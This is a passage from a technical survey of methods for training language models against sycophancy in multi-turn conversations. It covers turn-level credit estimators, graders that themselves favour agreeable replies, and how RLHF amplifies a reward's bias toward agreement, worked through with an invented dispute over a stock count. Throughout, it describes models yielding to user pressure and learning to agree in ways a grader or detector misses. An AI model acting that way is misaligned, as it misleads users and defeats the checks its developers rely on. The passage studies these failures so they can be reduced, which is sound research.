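$$A^{\text{mix}}_{i,t}=\alpha\,\frac{A^{\text{onward}}_{i,t}}{\sigma_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{\text{own}}_{i,t}}{\sigma}$$

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of the returns at turn *t*, and σ is the standard deviation of all the individual rewards. Returns depend on how much of the conversation is left, so they need a separate mean and standard deviation at each turn. The table shows all four estimators for seven of the replies, with α = 0.5 for the mixture.

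| Reply | One score per conversation | Rewards from the turn onward | Own reward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, turn 1 (holds 408) | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.00 |
| B, turn 1 (holds 408) | −0.3 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −0.34 |
| B, turn 3 (concedes) | −0.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.43 |
| C, turn 4 (concedes) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.76 |
| C, turn 5 (recovers) | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.83 |
| D, turn 4 (holds 408) | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.33 |
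| D, turn 5 (concedes) | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.26 |

Only the mixture divides by the standard deviations, so its magnitudes aren't comparable with those in the other columns. It scores B's concession much lower than B's sound opening, but the opening's score is still negative. It also distinguishes C's concession from D's sound reply in turn 4. Those two turns have the same return of 1 because C later recovers and D later gives in.

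Mixing can also reduce noise. If both parts have a variance of 1 and their correlation is *c*, the variance of the mixture is

$$1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c),$$

which is never more than 1 and is lowest at α = 0.5 (unless *c* = 1). Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the least noisy weight gives the best model, and they chose theirs by experiment.

*Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on models that process streaming video, uses a different mixture, blending the shared conversation score with the return from each turn onward. A late turn can then get negative credit even if the conversation scores above average overall, as in conversation D here.

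### Turns with different histories

All of these estimators compare replies from different conversations. At turn 5, A and D have never conceded, while B and C have conceded twice. Returning to 408 after two concessions may be much harder than repeating it, yet C's recovery and A's fifth reply get the same return-based advantage of +0.5. It would be fairer to compare C's recovery with how often the model recovers when it starts from C's exact history.

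*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about agents, models that act over many steps. Comparing steps that share their whole history would be most accurate, but such steps are rare and come in small groups. The method also compares steps that share less of their history, giving more weight to comparisons with more shared history. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in its training runs, comparing steps with exactly matching histories gave no signal for 33.7% of steps in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 44.5% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Matching histories is harder in free conversation, because two replies with the same answer usually differ in wording and the user responds to that wording.

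The developer can compare replies with matching histories by sampling several from the same point in a conversation. Doing this at every turn of every branch is impractical, because with four alternatives per turn, a five-turn conversation would require 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 replies. *RTPO* (2026) uses a sparser tree, in which alternative replies branch off from a shared point and each branch continues to the end of the conversation. Branching three alternatives off every turn of one main conversation would take 50 replies, compared with 20 for four separate conversations. Any difference between two branches from the same point can then come only from the reply itself and from chance in later turns. Chance still matters, because a good third reply may score 0 if the model handles the fourth turn badly.

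### The consistency loss on the same scale

A per-turn consistency loss can also be written as credit for each reply. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) derives this for the reverse KL divergence, the loss that OPCT uses. Minimising it is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Added up over the tokens of a reply, with the clean history $c_t$ for the teacher, this gives

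$$A^{\text{cons}}_t=\sum_j\Bigl[\log\pi_0(y_{t,j}\mid c_t,y_{t,<j})-\log\pi_\theta(y_{t,j}\mid h_t,y_{t,<j})\Bigr]$$

If the student and teacher have the same invented probabilities as before at every turn, each reply of 408 gets +0.46 and each reply of 418 gets −2.08. All 20 replies in the example then get the right sign, including B's opening, C's recovery and D's concession.

This works without credit assignment because every turn has its own target. The developer doesn't need a group of conversations to compare. The loss also still provides a training signal when the model concedes at the same turns in every conversation, whereas the single-score and return-based advantages would all be zero. However, like the own-reward estimator, the loss ignores how a turn affects later turns. Treating the teacher's probabilities as turn rewards and adding them up from each turn onward could account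 for those effects, as a later section explains.

### Finer credit in emotional support

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, covering January 2024 to July 2026. The three studies that follow test finer-grained credit in dialogue or tool use, but none of them trains against sycophancy. Mohsin and colleagues did, using a multi-part reward for single replies. The rate at which their models gave in to a follow-up challenge fell by only 0 to 4 points, far less than the rate at which they gave in to answers suggested in the question. A more detailed reward for single replies evidently does little to stop models from giving in on the next turn.

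In MICA, a model supports a distressed user over many turns. Qwen3-235B plays the user and also acts as judge during training. The judge tracks three kinds of need (to be understood, to be comforted and to be helped forward) as coordinates, with zero meaning that the user needs nothing more. The reward for a turn is how much closer the reply brings the user to zero:

$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t,\qquad \phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

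Rewarding the change in distance instead of the distance itself keeps a poor reply late in a good conversation from getting credit for earlier progress. Zhang and colleagues trained on 727 scenarios, with four conversations per scenario, each up to 15 or 30 turns long depending on the model. They set γ = 0.95 and α = 0.5. The test set was EMPA, 30 private cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and judges the result.

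| EMPA score, from Zhang and colleagues | Untrained | GRPO, one score per conversation | REINFORCE++, own rewards | MICA, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The GRPO runs used the same turn rewards and the same number of conversations as MICA, but added the rewards up into a single score. The gap of 8 to 30 points therefore comes from how training used the rewards. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that one shared score wastes information about individual turns.

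The case for mixing is weaker. On Qwen3-8B, the mixture scored 41.5, own rewards alone 38.5 and returns alone 36.1. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mixture scored 58.2, own rewards alone 50.8 and returns alone 54.5. But when Zhang and colleagues varied α on the smaller model, own rewards alone passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 cases, the equal mixture 9.0 and returns alone 8.4. Own rewards alone had passed only 6.0 in the other comparison, so results differ considerably between sets of runs. Mixing had a clearer effect on stability, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 2.55 cases with own rewards to 0.71.

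Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. But all the judges measured how well the model met the user's emotional needs. A user who badly wants to hear 418 might feel understood when the model concedes it, and a precise credit method would then assign credit to that turn and reinforce the concession.

### Redistributing credit without changing the total

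Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, keep the conversation's score and add a correction for each turn. Their simulated user, played by Qwen3-Max, has two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. The final values determine the conversation's score. The change after each reply gives a turn reward $r_{i,t}$, which is higher if the user becomes calmer or more trusting. Writing $A_i$ for the usual GRPO advantage and $\bar r_i$ for the conversation's average turn reward, the credit is

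$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\alpha\,(r_{i,t}-\bar r_i)$$

Subtracting the average (centring) makes the corrections cancel out within each conversation. With α = 1 and no centring, D's final concession would get 0.1 + 0 = +0.1, so training would still reward it. With centring, it gets 0.1 + (0 − 0.8) = −0.7, and C's recovery gets −0.1 + (1 − 0.6) = +0.3. In this example, the results are identical to those of the own-reward estimator. In EIBench, the final score and the turn rewards are on different scales, so Zhu and colleagues set α to 15.

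Qwen3-8B was trained on 2,009 scenarios, with eight conversations per scenario and up to eight turns per conversation, and tested on 213 other scenarios. A score of zero means that the user ends as they began. In the "defense" scenarios, the user pressures the model to give up a boundary, for example by granting a refund after the deadline.

| EIBench score for Qwen3-8B, from Zhu and colleagues | Defense scenarios | All scenarios |
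|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −21.4 | −22.4 |
| Trained without turn rewards | −16.0 | −4.9 |
| Trained with turn rewards, not centred | −2.0 | +10.0 |
| Trained with centred turn rewards | +0.2 | +22.4 |

The trained model also reached +16.6 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the simulated user, so the gain was not limited to conversations with Qwen3-Max. The gains were largest at weights of 10 to 15 and dropped at 20.

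Of the tasks in the three studies, defense scenarios are the closest to resisting pressure, and all 15 untrained models scored below zero on them. In one example, a customer demands a refund 35 days after buying, when the limit is 14 days. The untrained model repeats the rule until the customer is angrier than at the start. The trained model asks what went wrong, then offers to give a credit and request a fix for the missing feature. Zhu and colleagues consider this solution to be within the policy. But the score measures only the customer's mood and trust, so an unauthorised refund could have scored just as high.

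*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) also uses the user's reactions to assign credit to turns. It judges each reply by the user's next reaction, alongside a verified score for the final task. This needs no extra conversations or turn-level judge. For sycophancy, the user's reaction would be a risky signal, because the user who insists on 418 reacts best to a reply that agrees.

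### Correcting credit only where something went wrong

Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C³*, intervene after training has calculated the credit. They worked with agents that search for answers or shop online, and wrote rules to detect two faults, invalid actions and repeated search queries. In one PPO run, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in faulty turns had a positive advantage, so training was reinforcing them. C³ reverses that credit:

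$$\tilde A=-\kappa\,q\,A\qquad\text{if the token is in a detected fault and }A>0$$

Here *q* is the severity of the fault and κ is the model's average probability for the tokens in the faulty action, so the method corrects confident mistakes more strongly. All other credit stays the same. In conversation D, with *q* = 1 and κ = 0.4, the credit for the final concession would change from +0.1 to −0.04. C's recovery and B's opening would keep their undeserved blame, because the method never corrects negative credit.

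The relevant comparison is with a version of PPO whose reward penalised the same detected faults. The table also includes GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately.

| Results (%), from Jian and colleagues | Search questions answered correctly | Best WebShop success | Late WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.8 | 67.4 | – |
| PPO with penalties as turn rewards | 47.1 | 69.0 | 11.2 |
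| PPO with C³ | 50.2 | 70.8 | 60.8 |
| GDPO | 48.4 | 68.8 | 40.2 |
| GDPO with C³ | 49.2 | 71.4 | 70.0 |

Adding the penalties to the reward slightly lowered accuracy on the search questions and produced almost three times as many repeated queries as plain PPO (0.474% of questions compared with 0.159%). With C³, the rate was 0.064%. On WebShop, the penalties raised the best success rate a little, but performance later collapsed. By the end, 86% of responses ran out of space mid-reasoning. The faults that the penalties targeted had not become much more common, so the penalties may have disrupted behaviour they did not target.

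The gains on the search questions are less reliable than the averages suggest. Most of the improvement over PPO comes from one of the seven question sets, where accuracy rose by 11.5 points. The average gain across the other six is about 1 point. The published margins of error come from sampling answers repeatedly rather than repeating the training. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Jian and colleagues based κ on each token's own probability instead of the average over the action, accuracy fell to 45.2%, below the 47.6% for PPO in the same comparison.

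Using C³ against sycophancy would require a detector for yielding, which is much harder to write than a rule for repeated queries. A detector that marked every change of answer would also reverse the credit for changing the answer to 432 after the user reports an eighteenth box.

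## Graders that are themselves sycophantic

Conversation-level training works only if the grader can distinguish yielding from holding firm, and so do most methods of dividing credit among turns. The grader is usually a language model trained on much the same human preferences as the model it scores, and it reads transcripts in which the user presses for a particular answer. Grader sycophancy is the grader's tendency to favour replies that please that user.

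Suppose the bakery stock conversation can end in two ways. In one, the model keeps to 408 and the user signs off with "This is useless, I've counted them." In the other, the model explains that 418 makes sense after all, and the user writes "Finally, thank you." The second transcript looks better because the model's tone is agreeable and a user who was confident throughout leaves satisfied, though neither has anything to do with the number of items. A grader can check a multiplication, but it has no way to check the count in this conversation, so the user's gratitude may be the clearest sign of quality in the text.

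The rubric (the written grading instructions) can make a grader more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model write rubrics for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They paired each rubric with one for the opposite value and used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B on single replies with each of the 40 rubrics.

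After 1,000 steps, all 20 values had produced more unwarranted agreement than their opposites, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. A neutral rubric produced 37.9%. Training had amplified the gap from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, which was still small. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, some produced more unwarranted agreement than their opposites and others produced less.

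### The same argument from a user and side by side

An argument persuades a model more often when a user makes it than when the model sees it beside the answer it contradicts. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this on eight models from 2024 and 2025 with five sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected each model's reasoning and selected questions on which another model had reached a different answer. The tested model was right in about half of these cases. In one condition, the user's next message gave the other model's reasoning. In another, the tested model saw that reasoning beside its own original answer and was asked to choose the more accurate one. Other versions of the user's message gave only the other model's answer.

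| Rival answer accepted (%), averages from Kim and Khashabi | All cases | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Follow-up with the answer only, neutral wording | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be …" | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 |

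The split in the side-by-side row is an average of the published results for each model. Given the same reasoning, models gave up a right answer in 45% of cases when a user presented it and in 31% when they compared the two answers side by side. They also accepted fewer valid corrections side by side, so part of the difference is a general reluctance to switch. But the gap between the last two columns, which measures how well a model tells good challenges from bad ones, was widest side by side, at 24.6 points compared with 21.1.

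The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 86.0% of the arguments when they were presented as follow-ups and 56.5% when they were presented side by side. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite effect, accepting 37.6% as follow-ups and 46.1% side by side.

Flat assertion was the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive tone. But the neutral version also told the model to weigh the suggestion against its earlier analysis, so tone may not explain the whole difference between 24.1% and 84.5%.

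These models were judging challenges to their own answers, while a grader reads someone else's conversation and has no user to reply to. The experiment makes it plausible that a user's messages in a transcript sway the grader, but it doesn't test that directly. On a 25-point scale of argument quality, the rebuttals that succeeded scored 0.9 points higher on average than the answers they replaced, and those that failed scored 2.6 points lower. A grader may therefore miss a concession that comes with a good argument for the user's answer, even if it would catch a plain "OK, 418".

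### When grading errors reward yielding

Suppose a grader passes yielding conversations with probability *a* and fails firm ones with probability *b*. (Here the letters stand for the grader's error rates, not for the rates of sycophancy in clean and biased contexts.) If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a firm conversation earns 1 − *b* on average and a yielding one earns *a*. Firmness earns more only when

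$$(1-b)-a>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad a+b<1.$$

So a grader can make many mistakes and still train the model in the right direction. But *a* may differ between kinds of yielding. In an invented example, the grader wrongly fails 20% of firm conversations, perhaps because it rates them as unhelpful. It passes 10% of the conversations in which the model bluntly accepts 418, and 70% of those in which the model argues for 418.

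| Average reward | Firm | Blunt yielding | Well-argued yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| *b* = 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With *b* = 0.2, firmness scores higher than both kinds of yielding, but its lead over well-argued yielding is only 0.1, which is hard to learn from noisy grades. The lead over blunt yielding reaches twice its standard error after about two conversations of each kind, while the lead over well-argued yielding takes about 150.

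GRPO may reward well-argued yielding at first. If the model stays firm in 60% of conversations, yields with good arguments in 20% and yields bluntly in 20%, the average reward is 0.64. Well-argued yielding scores 0.7, which is above that average, so training initially makes it more likely. Its credit turns negative only after blunt yielding has become rare and the average has risen past 0.7.

With *b* = 0.35, well-argued yielding earns more than firmness, and further training won't correct this. The change could come from a harmless-looking new line in the rubric that asks for responsiveness to the user's concerns. Pooling the two kinds of yielding would hide the problem, because if they are equally common, *a* averages 0.4 and *a* + *b* is 0.75, which looks safe.

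### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens to the model when its reward favours agreement. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people prefer and then supplies the training reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal end point of training has a known form. It is the original model π₀ with each reply *y* to a prompt *x* reweighted by its reward:

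$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\bigl[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\bigr]$$

Now take a prompt that contains a user's false belief, and let *g*(*y*) be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the rate of endorsement by

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(g=1)-\Pr_{\pi_0}(g=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\bigl(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{Z}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

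Here *p* is the original rate of endorsement, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over endorsing and non-endorsing replies. Sycophancy rises exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the original model almost never endorses the belief, so a biased reward does little harm in that case.

When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition reduces to comparing average rewards. For a pass/fail grader, endorsing replies earn *a* on average and the others earn 1 − *b*, which gives the *a* + *b* condition again. When β is small, the highest rewards dominate, and a minority of high-scoring sycophantic replies can reverse the result.

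The invented grader shows both effects. Suppose that its errors are random within each kind of conversation, so the model can control only which kind it produces. Each kind then has its pass rate as its reward, and the formula gives these shares:

| Share of conversations (%) | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.2: firm | 60 | 82.5 | 95.7 |
| *b* = 0.2: blunt yielding | 20 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
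| *b* = 0.2: well-argued yielding | 20 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| *b* = 0.35: firm | 60 | 69.0 | 52.5 |
| *b* = 0.35: blunt yielding | 20 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| *b* = 0.35: well-argued yielding | 20 | 29.5 | 47.5 |

With *b* = 0.35 and the stronger penalty, well-argued yielding rises by half, but total yielding falls from 40% to 31%, so a developer judging by the total might reasonably call the training a success. With the weaker penalty, total yielding reaches 47.5%, and nearly all of it comes with a convincing argument.

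Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favor replies that agree with a user's wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" than when the user only suggested an answer. This is more direct evidence of grader sycophancy than *Challenging the Evaluator* provides, because the scorer judges replies to a user instead of defending its own answers. Some of these cases probably reflect reward models that couldn't identify the right answer.

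When the researchers optimised against the reward by sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

If the reward model has unlimited data and can represent people's preferences exactly, any bias it has comes from the preferences themselves. Let *P* be the probability that people prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one. The learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when the average of log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over such pairs is positive, which may not hold even if people choose endorsement most of the time. Suppose people slightly prefer the endorsing reply in nine pairs (*P* = 0.6) and strongly prefer the correcting one in a tenth (*P* = 0.01). They choose endorsement 54% of the time, but the average is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction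 on average.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human preferences lean only weakly toward sycophancy. They compared preferred and rejected replies in three public datasets, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of this was agreement with valid claims. For unwarranted agreement, the gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and 0.1 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). These results are consistent with the formal account, since optimisation can amplify a small lean, but a general human taste for flattery seems a poor explanation by itself.

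The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 may be a case of this amplification in a deployed product. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the change to too much weight on short-term preference signals. A reply that agrees with a user can earn approval at once, while the harm from bad advice appears later, if at all. But the update was not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward.

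### How far graders disagree

Graders can be unreliable enough that replacing one with another substantially changes a test's results. Pulipaka and colleagues found this when they repeated SycEval, an older test in which a user challenges the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 400 questions and then replied to a rebuttal backed by an invented citation. A grader marked the answers before and after the rebuttal as right or wrong against a reference, and any change in the mark counted as sycophancy. The test flagged 93 items with GPT-4o as grader and 40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 29 items were flagged with both.

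The graders thus disagreed on 75 items, or 19%, although each had a reference answer. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate was at least 9%. The researchers then read 20 items that Gemini had flagged and their own judge had cleared. In nine, the model had properly corrected a wrong answer, which SycEval counts as sycophancy by design. In the other 11, the model had kept to a right answer, and Gemini had marked the reply wrong because of its phrasing or format. Seven of those 11 replies began with a small concession before rejecting the user's claim. In training, such errors would raise *b* and teach the model not to be polite when it disagrees.

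Graders disagree more when there is no reference answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the same replies from two of the preference datasets for unwarranted agreement. Any two graders gave the same verdict in 71 to 78% of cases. Their Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.52. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 42.1% of replies, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6%.

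They agreed even less on which of two replies was more validating, giving the same verdict (one, the other or a tie) in 54 to 61% of cases, with κ between 0.29 and 0.41. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so a grader that ranks conversations in the wrong order harms training, while one that is too strict with all of them does not.

The same kind of grader does much better when checked against human labels. On 299 replies labelled by three of the researchers, it caught all 131 that the majority considered sycophantic and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168. These counts give error rates of *a* close to 0 and *b* about 0.14, far from the danger zone. But the researchers had discussed their disagreements before finalizing the labels, and these were single replies from a model that had not been trained on the grader's scores. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the grader passes,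 including sycophantic replies it misses, so *a* can rise during training even if the grader never changes.

A developer can track this by hand-labelling a sample of conversations before training and again at intervals, measuring error rates separately for blunt and well-argued yielding. Distinguishing *a* + *b* = 1.05 from 1 with reasonable confidence takes about 700 labelled conversations of each kind.

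### Making a grader harder to sway

When the correct answer is known, a program can compare it with the model's last answer and ignore what the user said. The program can't be sycophantic, but it needs the answer in a fixed format to avoid repeating the errors in the SycEval test. It also checks only the answer. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge flagged 37 replies that the SycEval test had passed with Gemini as grader. In those replies, the model reached the right conclusion but still flattered the user, hedged or accepted a false premise. Current models also give in least on questions with checkable answers.

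A developer can also use a language model only to identify answers, and score the conversation with a fixed rule. After each turn, the grader records which answer the model being graded supports (408, 418, 432 or none). The developer knows from the simulated user's instructions when new evidence arrives. The rule fails any conversation in which the model moves toward the user's answer without new evidence or ignores new evidence. Because the grader doesn't judge whether the conversation went well, the user's gratitude is less likely to affect the score.

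Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader first labels how well supported each of the user's claims is, then assigns the reply to one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. A fixed table turns the two labels into a verdict. On 99 expert-labelled examples that the grader hadn't seen, it matched the experts on 92.9%. Most errors came from confusing neighbouring types of reply.

Small reading errors add up over a conversation, however. If each record is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right in only 77% of conversations. A rule that fails a conversation for one unexplained change could then fail up to 23% of the conversations in which the model held firm. Deducting points for each unexplained change would reduce the effect of a single error. Open-ended advice is harder to record, since a reply about the bakery may favour the plan, oppose the date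 and praise the user's courage in one paragraph.

A rule can also compare a model's answers across conversations. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) have a model discuss each of 38 contested topics with three simulated users, one undecided, one in favour and one against. After five turns, a judge reads the transcript, labels the model's final reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal, and must quote evidence for the label. A rule then classifies the model as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both the supporter and the opponent. The median model among 13 was sycophantic on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued their case instead.

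This method is attractive for conversations like the one about the bakery because it catches sycophancy that looks reasonable in any single transcript. However, it needs at least two conversations for every verdict, and it can mistake a warranted update for sycophancy because the supporter and the opponent bring different facts and arguments. The judge is also still exposed to persuasive users' messages. Nogueira and colleagues used Qwen3.5-397B as the judge, partly because its verdicts were close to the consensus of other judges. As an assistant in the same debates, that model took the user's side on 92.1% of topics. It may well be steadier as a judge, as *Challenging the Evaluator* suggests, but its record as an assistant makes it a questionable choice for resisting a persistent user.

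Hiding the user's reactions takes less work. The developer can cut "Finally, thank you" from the end of the transcript, or replace the user's messages with a list of the facts they contain. The grader then can't reward the user's satisfaction directly, although the model's replies may still reveal it ("I'm so glad that helps!"). Cutting the eighteenth box along with the pressure would make a warranted update look like yielding, as with a clean history. A grader that can't see the user's distress also can't assess whether the model responded to it with care.

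The developer can use Kim and Khashabi's result more directly by taking the dispute out of the conversation. The grader would receive the facts, the model's final answer and the best alternative, without any indication of which answer the user wanted. In the stock example, the two answers would be 408 and 418, with the working for each. In the bakery example, they could be the model's advice and the strongest case for different advice. This requires a second model to write the alternative, and a weak alternative would make poor advice look good. Errors would also remain, since the models in that study still gave up 31% of their right answers in the side-by-side condition.

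Adding more graders may help only a little, and it can make the result worse. Suppose three graders err independently, each with *b* = 0.35 and *a* = 0.7 for well-argued yielding. A majority vote passes 71.8% of firm conversations and 78.4% of well-argued yielding ones, so yielding is wrongly favored by 6.6 points, up from 5 with a single grader. Voting reduces random errors, but here each grader is more likely to pass yielding than firmness, and voting widens that gap. With *b* = 0.2, firmness is favored, but voting increases its advantage only from 10 points to 11.2. Extra graders are more useful if they fail in different ways, for example if one reads the whole transcript and another sees only the final answers. A developer can also use their disagreements to choose which conversations to check by hand.

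A single overall score also means that warmth can make up for unwarranted agreement. If warmth and holding firm each earn one point, a warm concession and a curt refusal to concede both score 1. Separate scores allow the developer to give the point for warmth only when the model hasn't yielded, so the concession scores 0, the curt reply 1 and a firm, warm reply 2. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge distinguishes the two qualities with concrete tests. For sycophancy, it finds the sentence most favourable to the user and checks whether deleting it would change the recommendation. For warmth, it removes the sympathetic words and checks whether the rest still responds to the person who wrote in.

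Such a judge's score reflects the worst turn in a conversation, and later corrections don't raise it. That is reasonable in a test, but if the score were used as a training reward, it wouldn't reward a model for recovering at the third turn after conceding at the second.

With a separate score for unwarranted agreement, the developer also has to decide how heavily to penalise it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing endorsement of a user's false belief:

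$$\lambda=\max\Bigl\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Bigr\}$$

In the invented example with *b* = 0.35 and β = 0.05, subtracting about 0.015 from the reward of every yielding conversation only keeps total yielding at its original 40%, though all of it is now well-argued. A developer who wants less yielding needs a larger penalty. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training. Using it requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false and having a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under optimisation pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

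Per-turn consistency losses need no grader, but they pass on the teacher's own bias instead.

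## Training without a clean paired conversation, and combining the two signals

BCT trains a model to copy everything about the clean reply, including the fact that it never mentions the user's opinion. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes rate matching consistency training (RMCT), which matches only how often the model gives in. Because RMCT compares rates instead of replies, a developer can also apply it to conversations that have no clean version.

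### Matching how often the model gives in

The developer first picks a behaviour that a program can detect, such as ending on the answer the user suggested. The model then replies many times to the biased prompt and many times to the clean one. Let *T* be 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Write $p_x$ for the share of replies to the biased prompt *x* that show it, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the share on the clean prompt. Each reply to the biased prompt earns

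$$r=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})\,(T-p_x)$$

Suppose the model yields 40% of the time under pressure and 5% of the time without it. A yielding reply then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a firm one gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The rewards average to zero across replies under pressure, so they only shift probability from yielding replies to firm ones. Once the two rates match, both rewards are zero. If the rate under pressure falls below 5%, the signs reverse, which keeps the model from learning to reject the user's answer regardless of whether it is right.

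With the reference rate held fixed, the expected update follows the gradient of a squared difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla p_x=-\tfrac12\nabla\,(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})^2$$

Imran and colleagues train on these rewards with GRPO. If their version divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the size of the gap cancels out. In the example, the advantages would be about −1.73 and +1.15 whether the reference rate was 5% or 35%. Only the direction of the gap would matter, so the model needs to generate enough replies to get that direction right.

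### What rate matching changed

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on multiple-choice questions paired with someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using the same cue and five others. RMCT trained on 64 questions, with 128 replies to each version of each question, while BCT trained on 2,048 pairs mixed with 2,048 ordinary instruction examples. In preliminary runs, BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a clear effect. RMCT therefore needs far fewer questions, but the model had to generate 16,384 replies to them.

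The main measure is the share of questions on which adding the cue moves the answer to the suggested option. Both methods reduced this share on the cue used in training, and BCT reduced it more. Averaged over the other five cues, they did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT reduced the share on gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers trained on two kinds of cue instead of one, the methods had comparable effects on the remaining cues, so RMCT's advantage may depend on the training data.

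BCT failed on gpt-oss-20b mainly because it made one bias significantly worse, the only one in the test with two turns. In that test, the model's first reply is written to contain a wrong answer, such as "The best answer is: (B)", and the user then asks the model to reason step by step without relying on that reply. It is unclear why BCT worsened this bias, but it may make a model hold more firmly to whatever it appears to have said before. That would fit Chua and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo changed fewer correct answers after BCT when the user asked "Are you sure?". Holding to an earlier answer is right if that answer was sound, but harmful if the model has already conceded.

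These results are weak evidence about yielding in the strict sense, because the models rarely had a correct answer to give up. Without any cue, they got only 10 to 18% of the test questions right. Most of the changes are probably closer to what Yang and colleagues call deference.

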